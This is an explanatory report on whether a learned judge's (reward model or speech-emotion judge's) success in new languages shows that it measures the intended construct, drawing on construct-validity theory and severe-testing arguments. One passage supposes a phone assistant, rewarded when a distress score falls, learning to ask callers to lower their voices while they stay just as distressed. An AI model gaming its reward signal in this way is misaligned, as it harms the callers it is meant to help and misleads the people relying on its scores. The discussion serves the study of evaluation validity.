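# Does success in new languages and cultures show that a learned judge measures the intended concept?

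## Learned judges and tests in new languages

A learned judge is a machine-learning model trained to score or compare things the way people would. Developers build judges to decide which of two chatbot answers is more helpful, whether a summary is faithful to its source, or how upset a speaker sounds, mostly because human ratings are expensive to collect. Research on these judges focuses heavily on English, as Hong, Lee and colleagues note in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024), so judges are often used in languages for which nobody collected ratings. Good performance in those languages may suggest that a judge has learned the concept itself, such as helpfulness or distress, rather than a feature that accompanies it in English. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on how judges learn and on what exactly was new about the test.

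### Reward models and AI graders

The best-known learned judge is the reward model, whose scores developers use to train another model or to pick among its outputs. To build one, developers collect thousands of comparisons in which an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better answer. They then take a language model that has already been through general training and add a small output layer, which turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and an answer into a single number. They train the model to give the annotator's chosen answer a higher number than the other answer, without specifying what either number should be.

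The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, sets out, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which converts any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. For this difference of 1.5, the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that an annotator prefers A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. The penalty is 0.20 if she chose A and 1.70 if she chose B. In the second case, the training procedure adjusts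 the model to shrink or reverse the difference.

Adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability at 0.82, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The formula also has no term for helpfulness. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, a model that does little more than count words will also lower the penalty. The formula assumes that one number captures the worth of an answer and that it makes no difference who the annotator is, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that such assumptions often fail in practice. The assumption about annotators is a problem for a judge used across cultures, because the formula cannot represent a group of people who would have chosen differently.

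Developers mostly use a reward model in one of two ways. They can sample several answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. Or they can use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

To make an AI grader, a developer writes judging instructions for a general language model instead of training it on comparisons. The textbook reprints a well-known template from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, which instructs the model to act as an impartial judge of two answers, consider qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth, not let length affect its verdict, and give a short explanation first. Although such instructions describe the intended concept in words, research surveyed in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025)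 found that making them more detailed changes a grader's performance very little, which suggests that graders fall back on criteria they learned in training. Graders mostly evaluate finished systems while reward models supply a training signal, but developers also use graders to produce the comparisons on which they train reward models. Gehrmann lists weaknesses found in one or the other, including a preference for long answers, confident answers, and style over content.

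Some judges of speech are general audio models prompted for a verdict, and others are trained for the purpose. *UniSRM* (2026) reviews both kinds. *SDiaReward* (2026) trains a reward model for spoken dialogue on 11,000 preference pairs, about 200 hours of speech. Judges of emotion in the voice are often trained in a simpler way. Listeners rate each clip on a scale, and the model learns to predict the average rating.

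### A judge of distress

Suppose a team asks English-speaking listeners to rate the distress in recordings of English speakers on a scale from 1 to 7, and trains a model to predict the average rating for each recording. The team then asks Korean listeners to rate recordings of Korean speakers, and the model's scores closely follow their ratings. The model appears to have learned what distress sounds like, since none of the rated recordings in its training data included a Korean voice.

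This judge is imaginary, but Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, ran a similar experiment. They trained a speech model on 104 hours of English podcast clips rated from 1 to 7 for arousal (how activated or calm the speaker sounds), valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is) and dominance. They then ran it on Taiwanese Mandarin recordings rated under the same protocol. Distress, at least the agitated kind, would roughly correspond to high arousal and low valence.

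Psychologists would call distress the construct here, the attribute that the score is meant to measure. A proxy is a feature that correlates with the construct in some data but is not the construct itself. A distress judge could easily rely on several proxies.

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI judges of speech quality by varying the intensity, content and emotional delivery of recordings under controlled conditions. The judges consistently rewarded louder audio. Huo and colleagues call this an acoustic shortcut, meaning that a judge treats a striking cue as evidence of quality when the cue is irrelevant, or gives it more weight than human listeners do. A judge of distress would, if anything, have more reason to rely on loudness, since distressed people often raise their voices.

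Pitch could also serve as a proxy, but it could mislead a judge. Geng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, measured emotional speech in Chinese, German and English. Across the three languages together, mean pitch was nearly five semitones higher in angry speech than in neutral speech and about four and a half higher in happy speech, while sad speech did not differ reliably from neutral. (In the English recordings alone, emotion had no statistically significant effect on mean pitch.) A judge that tracked pitch would therefore score happy and angry speakers similarly and fail to distinguish reliably between sad and neutral ones. In *BERSting at the Screams* (2025), a benchmark of shouted and distant speech, acoustic measurements also separated high-arousal from low-arousal emotions better than they separated the emotions within either group. Shouting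 and distance from the phone had larger effects than emotion did.

Crying and screaming are another proxy for distress, and engineers have sometimes chosen it on purpose. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) reviews earlier detectors that looked for screams as the expression of distress. Such a detector can identify screams very accurately and still miss someone who describes a disaster in a flat voice.

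Finally, the judge may depend on the words. Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, synthesised speech in a neutral tone and varied only the sentiment of the text. A voice-emotion model's valence predictions changed with positive and negative wording, but its arousal predictions did not. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) found that the words alone gave results that rivalled and in some cases beat those of acoustic models. Liang (2025), in *When speech becomes emotional*, controlled for wording by having Dutch and Korean actors speak a single sentence that both could pronounce and that meant nothing in either language. Most recordings lack this control, and because people in distress tend to say distressing things, a judge that appears to recognise distress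 in the voice may be responding to the words.

### What counts as new

Researchers call test data out of distribution when they follow a different statistical pattern from the training data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers on language technology, makes this precise. Write x for an input, such as a recording, and y for its label, such as a rating. The joint distribution splits into two factors:

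p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Here p(x) describes which inputs turn up, and p(y | x) describes which label a given input receives. A test is out of distribution if either factor changes. If only the inputs change, a given recording would still get the same rating as before. The labelling can also change, as in the review's example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Moving the distress judge from English to Korean voices changes the inputs. It also changes the labelling if Korean listeners would rate the same voice differently from English-speaking listeners, and nobody can assume in advance whether they would. Testing the judge against ratings of Korean voices by the original English-speaking raters is therefore different from testing it against ratings by people recruited in Seoul.

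The claim that a judge "works in new languages" can also cover quite different changes of setting. The mildest is translating the test content into a new language. Hong and colleagues tested English-trained reward models on an English benchmark of better and worse answers that they had translated into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. The questions, the answers and the verdicts on which answer is better all come from the English original, and the test did not require Korean readers, for example, to agree with those verdicts.

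Native content changes more. The Taiwanese recordings contain whatever people in Taiwan happened to be talking about, and annotators rated those clips. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) likewise took reward models trained in one language and tested them on summaries in another, using six languages that each had their own human ratings. They assumed that a good English text remains good in Spanish translation. They considered this a mild assumption, but acknowledged in a footnote that people's judgments may differ more across languages when a task touches on culture.

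Success in one culture does not show that a learned judge will succeed in another, even when both cultures share a language. Neiberg, Laukka and Elfenbein (2011), in *Intra-, inter-, and cross-cultural classification of vocal affect*, trained classifiers on portrayals of 11 emotions by English-speaking actors from different nations. Relative performance fell by 26 to 34 per cent when the classifiers were trained on one culture and tested on another.

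A new kind of task is different because it changes the construct itself. If a hospital used the distress scores to rank callers by medical urgency, it would be using them to measure something they were never meant to measure, even if every caller spoke English. For example, a man with chest pain may sound calm. Success with one of these changes gives only limited support to claims about the others, so reports of "generalisation" that do not specify the change are hard to use.

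Nearly all current judges start from a base model, a general network that developers have pretrained on large amounts of text or speech before introducing any ratings. If the pretraining data included Korean, a Korean test is new only for the judging task. Wu and colleagues explicitly rely on this. They expect a reward model to carry over to another language as long as it understands that language, which the base model's multilingual pretraining makes possible. Hong and colleagues, whose base models were also multilingual, credit much of their success to representations that the base models already had. Such experiments test whether a judging skill learned from English ratings works with the base model's existing knowledge of Korean. They don't show whether that skill would carry over to a language absent from both the pretraining data and the ratings.

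Some speech studies use stricter tests. Geng and colleagues used three base models, one each pretrained on Chinese, German and English. In one setting, they gave each model its emotion training in its pretraining language and then tested it in another, so the test language was new at both stages. The base model in Halmai and Gosztolya's experiment had learned mostly from English. Outsiders usually cannot check whether a language is new to a closed commercial model, and the 2022 review found that a growing share of studies assumed their test data differed from the training data. The problem is worse for an AI grader, which may have had no separate training on the judging task. Whether a language is new to it then depends entirely on data that few people have seen.

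### Evidence and certification

Transfer here means that a judge's scores agree well with local people's judgements in a language or culture absent from its task-specific training data. The question is how far transfer supports the conclusion that the scores measure the intended construct and not a proxy.

The 2022 review describes a presupposition, shared by many researchers, that a model which has truly learned a task should also manage it in settings unlike its training, so failure there proves it had not learned the task as intended. Wu and colleagues likewise expect a model that can judge quality in one language to do so in others. Both inferences go from having an ability to succeeding in new settings. This report concerns the converse, inferring the ability from success in new languages and cultures, which needs its own defence.

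The claim also has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, transfer is some evidence that the judge measures the construct, because transfer is more likely if the judge measures it than if it does not. In the stronger version, transfer certifies the judge, so that people could rely on the scores as measurements of distress without further testing. A developer choosing between two experimental judges may need only some evidence, but a crisis line that uses the scores to decide who waits needs much more.

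As an invented example, suppose that before the Korean test someone puts 50 per cent on the judge tracking distress, 30 per cent on its tracking English words and 20 per cent on its tracking loudness. Suppose also that distressed Koreans raise their voices about as often as distressed English speakers do. A judge of distress or of loudness would then have a 90 per cent chance of passing the test, and a judge of English words a 10 per cent chance. If the judge passes, Bayes' rule reweighs each hypothesis by how well it predicted that result. Distress rises to 68 per cent, loudness rises to 27 per cent and English words fall to 5 per cent. The test has nearly eliminated English words as an explanation, but the odds of distress against loudness are still five to two, the same as before the test.

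## What it means to measure a construct

Psychologists were debating how a score could measure something nobody can observe directly decades before anyone trained a learned judge. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association considered what publishers should investigate before releasing a test and distinguished four types of validity. Three of them require a standard that investigators already accept: a later outcome the test should predict, a present diagnosis it should match, or a body of material its questions should sample. The committee added construct validity for attributes that have no such standard. Distress and helpfulness are two such attributes. Listeners' ratings provide evidence about distress but don't measure it directly.

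### The network around a construct

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed the committee's idea into a theory in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They held that a scientific term gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. For anxiety, these laws would describe what brings it on, how it affects thinking and how anxious people behave. They called such a system of laws a nomological network, and required some of the laws to involve something observable. Anyone who claims that a test measures anxiety places its scores in this network, and can then derive predictions that may turn out false.

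They illustrated this with an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough if X is only supposed to predict sweating, but if X is supposed to measure proneness to anxiety, there is a rival explanation, because academically ambitious students might also sweat at a bad mark. The investigator therefore looks further and finds that X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.55 with how badly people think after a painful electric shock, and that it has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims. Ambition could explain the exam result but does not easily explain the other findings.

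For the distress judge, the network might include the laws that people are more distressed just after bad news than before it, that they calm down when somebody helps them, and that traffic outside the window makes little difference. The Korean test adds the prediction that the scores will follow Korean listeners' ratings. Its success counts for more if it differs greatly from the predictions that have already succeeded. Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to successes with outwardly diverse outcomes than to successes with very similar ones. If tests in ten languages all have strangers rating short clips from 1 to 7, only the language has varied. A single English test of whether scores fall after a caller gets help might well add more evidence than a test in an eleventh language.

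Changing the language can still provide evidence against some explanations, as another of their examples shows. An investigator finds that scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities cluster together, and concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a block puzzle with instructions in pantomime turns out to belong to the same cluster, which makes the purely verbal interpretation suspect. In the same way, the Korean test counts against the "English words" explanation of the judge's success, though not against the loudness explanation.

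The human ratings a judge agrees with may also be flawed. Cronbach and Meehl imagined checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, then learning that the psychiatrist had called an easygoing patient rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter. The ratings were no more authoritative than the test. When several such measures agree, they wrote, we should conclude that all of them assess some common factor. If Korean listeners overrate loud speakers, a judge that also favors loudness will agree with them, and the common factor will include loudness.

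Failure is also ambiguous. If a judge disagrees with Korean listeners, it may not be measuring distress, but Korean speakers may also express distress differently, or the raters may have misunderstood the scale. Cronbach and Meehl held that when a prediction fails, any step that led to it may be at fault. This counts against the common assumption in language technology research that failure in a new setting proves a model never learned the task.

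Cronbach and Meehl wanted investigators to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the construct, and they showed how to set rough limits on that share. The square of the correlation between two measures gives the proportion of variance they share. Suppose that creativity is, by definition, independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent of the creativity test's reliable variance does not come from creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that draws on creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower limit on the share that does, which puts that share between 36 and 84 per cent. One successful comparison of a learned judge's scores with ratings leaves a similarly wide range.

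### Distress and arousal in one table

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this reasoning into a procedure that requires two kinds of evidence. Evidence is convergent when independent ways of measuring an attribute agree, and discriminant when a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other attributes. They treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because scores depend on both what people measure and how they measure it. For instance, raters let their general impression of a person influence every rating they give. In one old set of ratings, those for teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with those for the quality of their voices.

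To separate the trait from the method, an investigator has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulate all the correlations. Suppose the team trains its judge to score English recordings for arousal as well as distress, and asks listeners to rate both. The numbers below are invented. Those in brackets show how consistent each measure is across two halves of the same recordings.

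| | Judge: distress | Judge: arousal | Listeners: distress | Listeners: arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: distress | (0.92) | | | |
| Judge: arousal | 0.88 | (0.93) | | |
| Listeners: distress | 0.62 | 0.66 | (0.85) | |
| Listeners: arousal | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.55 | (0.88) |

The judge's distress scores correlate at 0.62 with listeners' ratings of distress, which meets Campbell and Fiske's first requirement, that two measures of the same trait agree substantially. They also required this correlation to be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. The judge fails this requirement, because its *arousal* scores correlate at 0.66 with the distress ratings, and its distress scores correlate at 0.64 with the arousal ratings.

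Nor does 0.62 exceed the judge's correlation between its own two scores, as they would also have liked. That correlation is 0.88, nearly as high as the judge's agreement with itself, whereas listeners distinguish the two traits much more clearly, at 0.55. The "distress" score is largely an arousal score with a different label. (Campbell and Fiske's remaining requirement, that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, needs at least three traits.)

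Campbell and Fiske discussed a real example of this, a study of animals' drives in which hunger and thirst, both measured by activity in a wheel, correlated at 0.87. That was about as high as the correlation between repeated measurements of either drive.

Suppose the team then reports a correlation of 0.60 in Korea between the judge's distress scores and local ratings of distress. This repeats the 0.62 cell of the English table with new speakers. Campbell and Fiske complained that most published studies offered fragments like this, with one trait measured by two methods, and that such fragments tended to hide how poor the measures were. A full Korean table would be far more informative. If it showed the same pattern as the English one, the team would have learned that its judge measures arousal in Korean speakers too.

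### Arguments for a use

Messick (1987), in *Validity*, argued that construct validity is the only type of validity and that several lines of evidence must support it. In his 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he defined validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions people base on test scores. Validity therefore applies to an interpretation of a test's scores, for particular people and a particular purpose, and not to the test itself.

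Messick distinguished six aspects of this judgement. The content aspect is whether the material covers the construct, and the substantive aspect is whether the processes that produce the scores are the ones the theory describes. The structural aspect is whether the parts of the score are combined in the same way as the parts of the construct. Generalisability is whether scores keep their properties and interpretation across groups, settings and tasks. The external aspect covers correlations with other measures, including Campbell and Fiske's two kinds, and the consequential aspect covers the effects of using the scores.

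The Korean test belongs mainly under generalisability, with some bearing on the external aspect. Messick did not think generalisability a minor matter, since this is the evidence that sets the boundaries of what a score means. But a team can learn that its scores behave alike in London and Seoul without learning what they are scores of. (It would need more than a correlation to establish even that a 5 stands for the same amount of distress in both cities, a property called measurement equivalence.)

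He also named two threats to validity, and both can persist when a judge is used in a new language or culture. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct, as when a caller scores higher because she is shouting over traffic. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a measure leaves out part of the construct. For example, a judge trained on weeping and shouting may give low scores to people who go quiet and flat when they are desperate. If the Korean recordings also consist mostly of weeping and shouting, the judge will pass and no one will notice the gap.

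What counts as irrelevant depends on how people define the construct, and Messick called this a tricky and contentious issue. Skill in communicating mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs to the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers' standards describe. Similarly, loudness may be part of how distressed a caller *sounds* to strangers but irrelevant to how distressed she *is*. A team has to specify which of these it means to measure before it can learn much from a correlation with ratings.

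Michael Kane's argument-based approach, which he set out in 1992 and developed over the next two decades, makes the reasoning more explicit. The developer writes down every inference between the raw performance and the decision, and then looks for evidence where the argument most needs it. Kane and Bridgeman (2017), in *Research on Validity Theory and Practice at ETS*, refer to the result as an interpretation/use argument. For a crisis line that uses the distress judge to decide who waits, the chain would run roughly as follows:

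1. Scoring: the number the judge gives a recording is an accurate summary of what it is supposed to score in that recording.
2. Generalisation: a few seconds of speech are enough to estimate the score the caller would get over the whole call.
3. Extrapolation: callers with higher scores really are more distressed.
4. Decision: answering the most distressed callers first is a good policy, and the scores are accurate enough to carry it out.

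A successful test in Korean mostly supports the third step for Korean callers, to the extent that listeners' ratings reflect distress. It does not support the fourth, because a judge could match the ratings closely on average and still wrongly score the few callers who most urgently need help. The argument for using the judge would then fail at the fourth step, even if the judge had passed tests in many languages.

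The argument can be incomplete even when it is written down. Kane's example was a placement test that sends students to remedial algebra or calculus, for which he examined seven assumptions. Messick objected that none of them explicitly addressed how the test combined its parts. Nobody had checked whether strength in some algebra skills should make up for weakness in others, as it does in a total score.

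### Validity as a causal fact

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, validity is a fact about the test and the world, whether or not anyone has investigated it. Networks, correlations and arguments may help people find out whether a test is valid, but they are not part of its validity. A test is either valid or not, though it can measure more or less precisely.

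Transfer is then indirect evidence, because it shows that scores and ratings vary together but not why. Suppose the English team recorded its distressed speakers in a crisis centre with a humming air conditioner and its calm speakers in a quiet studio. The judge might learn to detect the hum instead of the distress. If a Korean team used the same arrangement, the judge's scores would still follow the Korean ratings, even though distress had no effect on the scores. The direct test is to vary the distress and keep the room the same. Cronbach and Meehl recommended experiments of this general kind, and considered a retest with an experimental intervention more powerful than an ordinary retest.

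Loudness is a harder case for the definition given by Borsboom and colleagues. Distress makes many people raise their voices, which raises the score, so the definition, taken literally, makes a loudness meter a valid but very imprecise measure of distress. That may be reasonable, since a mercury thermometer also works through an intermediate step, the expansion of a liquid, and we still accept that it measures temperature. But the expansion of mercury depends on very little besides temperature, while loudness depends on the room, the phone, the speaker's habits and whether she is pleased or furious. For a developer who needs to know how far to trust a score, the two threats Messick named are more useful here than a yes-or-no verdict on validity.

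The disagreement is clearest when someone puts the judge to a new use. Suppose the judge does respond to distress in Korean voices, and the hospital uses it to rank callers by medical urgency. By Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the judge is still just as valid a measure of distress, but the hospital is using it for the wrong purpose. For Messick and Kane, the hospital is making a new claim, that the judge's scores reflect medical urgency, and the Korean result supports very little of that claim.

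### Reliability and external validity

Reliability and external validity are easy to confuse with construct validity. Reliability is consistency of measurement. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) separates several forms of it, including stability when the same test is repeated and consistency across prompts that differ in wording but not meaning. In the literature on experiments, external validity is whether a causal relationship found in one study holds beyond it. For a judge, the corresponding question is whether its relation to people's ratings holds for other speakers and settings.

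A judge can have any one of the three without the other two:

- Reliability alone: the judge gives every recording a 4. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare such an instrument to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading.
- Construct validity alone: an AI grader's scores for English callers jump about by two points from run to run, but their average over fifty runs follows the callers' distress and nothing else. With Korean callers even the average is useless.
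- External validity alone: a grader's scores are just as erratic, and on average they respond to loudness. They correlate weakly with listeners' ratings of distress, and do so equally weakly in every country.

In the middle case, a very unreliable judge is of little practical use even if distress drives its scores, because noise limits how closely a single score can follow anything. Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one continuum, with reliability as agreement between two very similar attempts to measure a trait and validity as agreement between two very different ones. A Korean test changes the speakers and the raters but keeps the judge and, usually, the rating task. Success on it is most directly evidence of external validity. Whether it is also evidence about the construct depends on which rival explanations, if true, would have made the judge fail.

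### Construct validity in AI evaluation

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this vocabulary into machine learning. They argued that many harms people attribute to algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and what a system measures. One example was American health care software that used the cost of patients' past treatment to judge who would benefit from extra care. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs.

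Work since then has mostly concerned tests of AI models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined statistical methods for extracting a few underlying "capabilities" from models' scores on many benchmarks. The capabilities extracted by existing methods were often proxies for model size. Larger models do better on most tests, so a factor that tracks size will appear across benchmarks, whatever skill it is labeled as. Kearns built a method that accounts for size separately, and supported it partly with evidence that its capability estimates better predicted results on benchmarks left out of the analysis. This resembles an argument from transfer, but it is more persuasive than such arguments usually are because Kearns had identified the main rival explanation, model size, and included it in the statistical model.

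Chen and colleagues apply the idea to judges. They point out that most tests of judges check whether a verdict stays the same after an irrelevant edit (surface stability), but not whether it changes when an edit changes the construct (construct sensitivity). They also found a problem with the labels, human and other, that judges have to match. Across five public sets, simple predictors using only surface features of a pair of answers reproduced 55 to 67 per cent of the labels, including 67.4 per cent of the human votes in MT-Bench.

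Efforts to remove such a clue can backfire. RewardBench, a test for reward models, controlled for length by requiring the better answer to be no longer than the worse one. As a result, choosing the shorter answer was correct for 59.7 per cent of pairs. Cronbach and Meehl's worry about the psychiatrist and the desk blotter applies here almost unchanged. Translating such a test into Korean may well preserve the clue.

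Lin argues that more ambitious claims need more evidence. Someone who uses a language model to classify text mainly needs accuracy against a given standard, stability across prompts and well-calibrated probabilities. Someone who builds a psychological instrument from the model's outputs also needs internal consistency and a selective pattern of correlations with other measures. Developers can describe a distress judge either way. If its scores are only meant to predict what a panel of listeners would say, comparing its scores in Korean with Korean listeners' judgments tests nearly the whole claim. If they are meant to measure distress itself, the comparison tests much less, because the panel is one imperfect measure among several.

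Borsboom's requirement that the attribute exist also matters more for some judges than for others. Lin uses it to criticize studies that give anxiety questionnaires to language models, since a model can endorse a sentence about worrying even if the model contains nothing that the score could refer to. The distress judge is meant to measure an attribute of the caller, and few people doubt that callers can be distressed. It is less clear whether helpfulness meets the requirement. If an answer is helpful only to a particular person with a particular need, there may be no single quantity in the answer for a reward model to measure, in any language.

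### Convenient correlations

A philosophical objection is that this theory describes an ideal that hardly anyone follows. In *Is Construct Validity Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) grant that weighing many kinds of evidence about a construct is defensible in principle, but argue that researchers who validate well-being questionnaires avoid theory in practice. They say these researchers gather a narrow range of easily obtained correlations, find that the numbers look about right, and declare the questionnaire valid without much thought about what well-being is.

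The complaint dates back to at least 1959, when Campbell and Fiske reported that tables covering several traits and several methods were rare, and that those they could find showed poorer validity than most psychologists would have expected. Schimmack finds in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl advised, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

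A defender can reply that this is a reason to do the work properly, and Schimmack himself recommends more rigorous testing along Cronbach and Meehl's lines. Their original rules were strict enough. They insisted that investigators state the theory behind a test clearly enough for others to reject it, and they wanted negative results published to warn users. They also defended the use of correlations, because a well-chosen pattern of them can rule out a rival explanation, as it did with academic ambition.

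This reply seems right about the theory, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The same theory lets an investigator respond to a failed prediction by revising the network instead of the test. Cronbach and Meehl saw this danger and required fresh data after every such revision, but the rule is hard to enforce when researchers seldom state their networks. Borsboom's definition would at least require researchers to say how the attribute is supposed to produce the score, which they can avoid doing if they only have to show many correlations they expected.

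Multilingual tests of learned judges are open to the same criticism. Once a benchmark exists in English, it takes little effort to translate it or to run a judge on ratings that others have already collected. A developer can report agreement in a dozen languages without specifying what distress should correlate with besides a listener's rating, or what should be able to change without affecting the score.

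## The argument from successful transfer to validity

A developer who reports agreement in a dozen languages and concludes that the judge measures distress is assuming several things besides the agreement. Written out in the way Kane recommended, the argument has four premises:

- (A) The judge's scores agree with the local labels, meaning the judgements of people in the new language or culture.
- (B) A judge that tracked a proxy would not have agreed with them.
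- (C) The local labels are labels of the same construct as the original ones.
- (D) The change of language or culture resembles the changes the judge will meet in use.

If A, B and C are true, the judge measured the construct in the test recordings. D extends this to the recordings the judge will score later. The team can establish A from its results, but B, C and D need separate evidence because they concern how a different judge would have scored, what the raters had in mind and what will happen later.

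B, C and D can each be false even if A is true. B is false if a loudness meter would also have agreed with the Korean labels. C is false if the Korean questionnaire used a word closer to "agitated" than to "distressed", in which case a judge of agitation would match the labels well. D is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a company trains a phone assistant to calm callers and rewards it whenever the judge's distress score falls. The assistant could learn to ask callers to lower their voices, which might reduce the score but leave them just as distressed. Tests in Korean and ten other languages would not have revealed this, because nobody in those recordings was trying to lower a score.

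The weaker claim, that transfer is some evidence of validity, can be true even if B is false of some proxies, as long as B is true of others. For transfer to establish that a judge measures the intended concept, B has to hold for every proxy the judge might plausibly have learned.

### What a success rules out

Developers normally check a new judge on English recordings that they held back from training. A judge that relies on English words, or on the hum in one recording room, will pass this check because the held-back recordings contain them too. Such features are local proxies, which track the construct where the judge learned them but not in the new setting. A judge that relied on one would probably fail in Korean, and the developers could not have corrected this in training because they had no Korean ratings.

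The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on this kind of risk. Mayo (2024) holds that a claim has evidence in its favour only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found it flawed if it were. She calls that probability the severity of the test. Mayo (2004) adds that if a test would very probably have detected a particular error and did not, that is a good indication that the error is absent. In the earlier example, a judge of English words had only a 10 per cent chance of passing in Korean, so the test had a 90 per cent chance of failing such a judge. If the team's judge passes, the team can fairly conclude that it is not simply following English words.

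Transfer tests also have an advantage over more targeted checks, because nobody has to think of the proxy beforehand. Someone would design a targeted check for the hum of an air conditioner only if they already suspected that the judge relied on it. A test with new speakers, new rooms and a new language removes the hum along with many other local proxies.

But a test can be severe for one flaw and weak for another. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (Mayo, 2025) allows for this by defining severity for claims that may be false "or specifically flawed". Some proxies are travelling proxies, which still track the construct in the new setting, as loudness might. In the same example, the test had only a 10 per cent chance of detecting a judge that measured loudness.

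A defender of transfer might reply that success in forty languages would be an astonishing coincidence if the judge had not learned the concept. Discussing a similar line of thought in her *Response to Ben Recht's post* (2024), Mayo distinguishes ruling out coincidence from finding evidence for a research hypothesis, and holds that a result supports only a discrepancy of the sort the test was probing. Forty successes do rule out luck, but they don't show that the judge learned the intended concept, because a judge of loudness could also have succeeded without luck.

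### Why more languages add so little

Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, treats "highly well tested" and "highly probable" as different goals. A developer deciding whether to deploy a judge may still want a probability, which is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. One Korean success left the odds that the judge measures distress rather than loudness unchanged, and many successes also leave them unchanged.

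As an invented example, suppose someone thinks a judge has a 0.30 probability of tracking the concept, 0.35 of tracking a local proxy and 0.35 of tracking a travelling proxy. The judge will pass a test in a new language with probability 0.9 if it tracks the concept or a travelling proxy, and 0.1 if it tracks a local proxy. After one success, multiplying each starting probability by its pass rate gives 0.27, 0.035 and 0.315, which add up to 0.62. The probability that the judge tracks the concept is now 0.27 / 0.62, or about 0.44. Repeating the calculation for further successes, and treating the tests as independent, gives the following.

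| Successes | Concept | Local proxy | Travelling proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.435 | 0.056 | 0.508 |
| 2 | 0.458 | 0.007 | 0.535 |
| 3 | 0.461 | 0.001 | 0.538 |
| No limit | 0.462 | 0 | 0.538 |

In general, after n successes:

P(concept) = 0.30 / (0.65 + 0.35 × (1/9)^n)

Only the last term in the denominator, which comes from the local proxies, depends on n. It shrinks ninefold with each success, so the probability rises towards, but never above, 0.30 / 0.65, or about 0.46. The odds of the concept against a travelling proxy stay at six to seven, however many languages the judge succeeds in. The first success raises the probability most because half of the judges that don't track the concept, weighted by their probability, would have failed. Nearly all the remaining judges that don't track the concept measure travelling proxies, and they would pass the next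 test about as often as a judge of the concept would. Success also makes a travelling proxy more likely than it was before any test.

The ceiling depends on the starting probabilities. Someone who considers travelling proxies rare might give them a probability of 0.05 and local proxies 0.65, which would make the ceiling 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86. Much of the disagreement over how far to trust transfer is therefore about how common travelling proxies are, which experiments on judges could investigate.

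The ceiling also depends on the two pass rates being equal. If a travelling proxy passed with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, each success would slightly favour the concept, and ten independent successes would raise its probability from 0.30 to about 0.74. This is the most promising basis for an argument from many languages, but it works only if the successes are independent, and there are at least three reasons to doubt that.

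The first is that languages and cultures are related. A proxy that depends on English vocabulary may partly work in German, which shares many word roots with English, and if it works in German, it has a good chance of working in Dutch. Suppose a local proxy that has passed one test passes the next with probability 0.8. If the original pass rates are otherwise unchanged, the second success raises the probability that the judge measures the intended concept only from 0.435 to 0.438. If the tests had been independent, it would have risen to 0.458.

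A judge can also succeed across languages because the tests are translations of the same benchmark. If a team translates a benchmark whose better answers tend to be shorter, as RewardBench's do, into ten languages, a judge that prefers short answers will probably do well in all ten because of that one clue.

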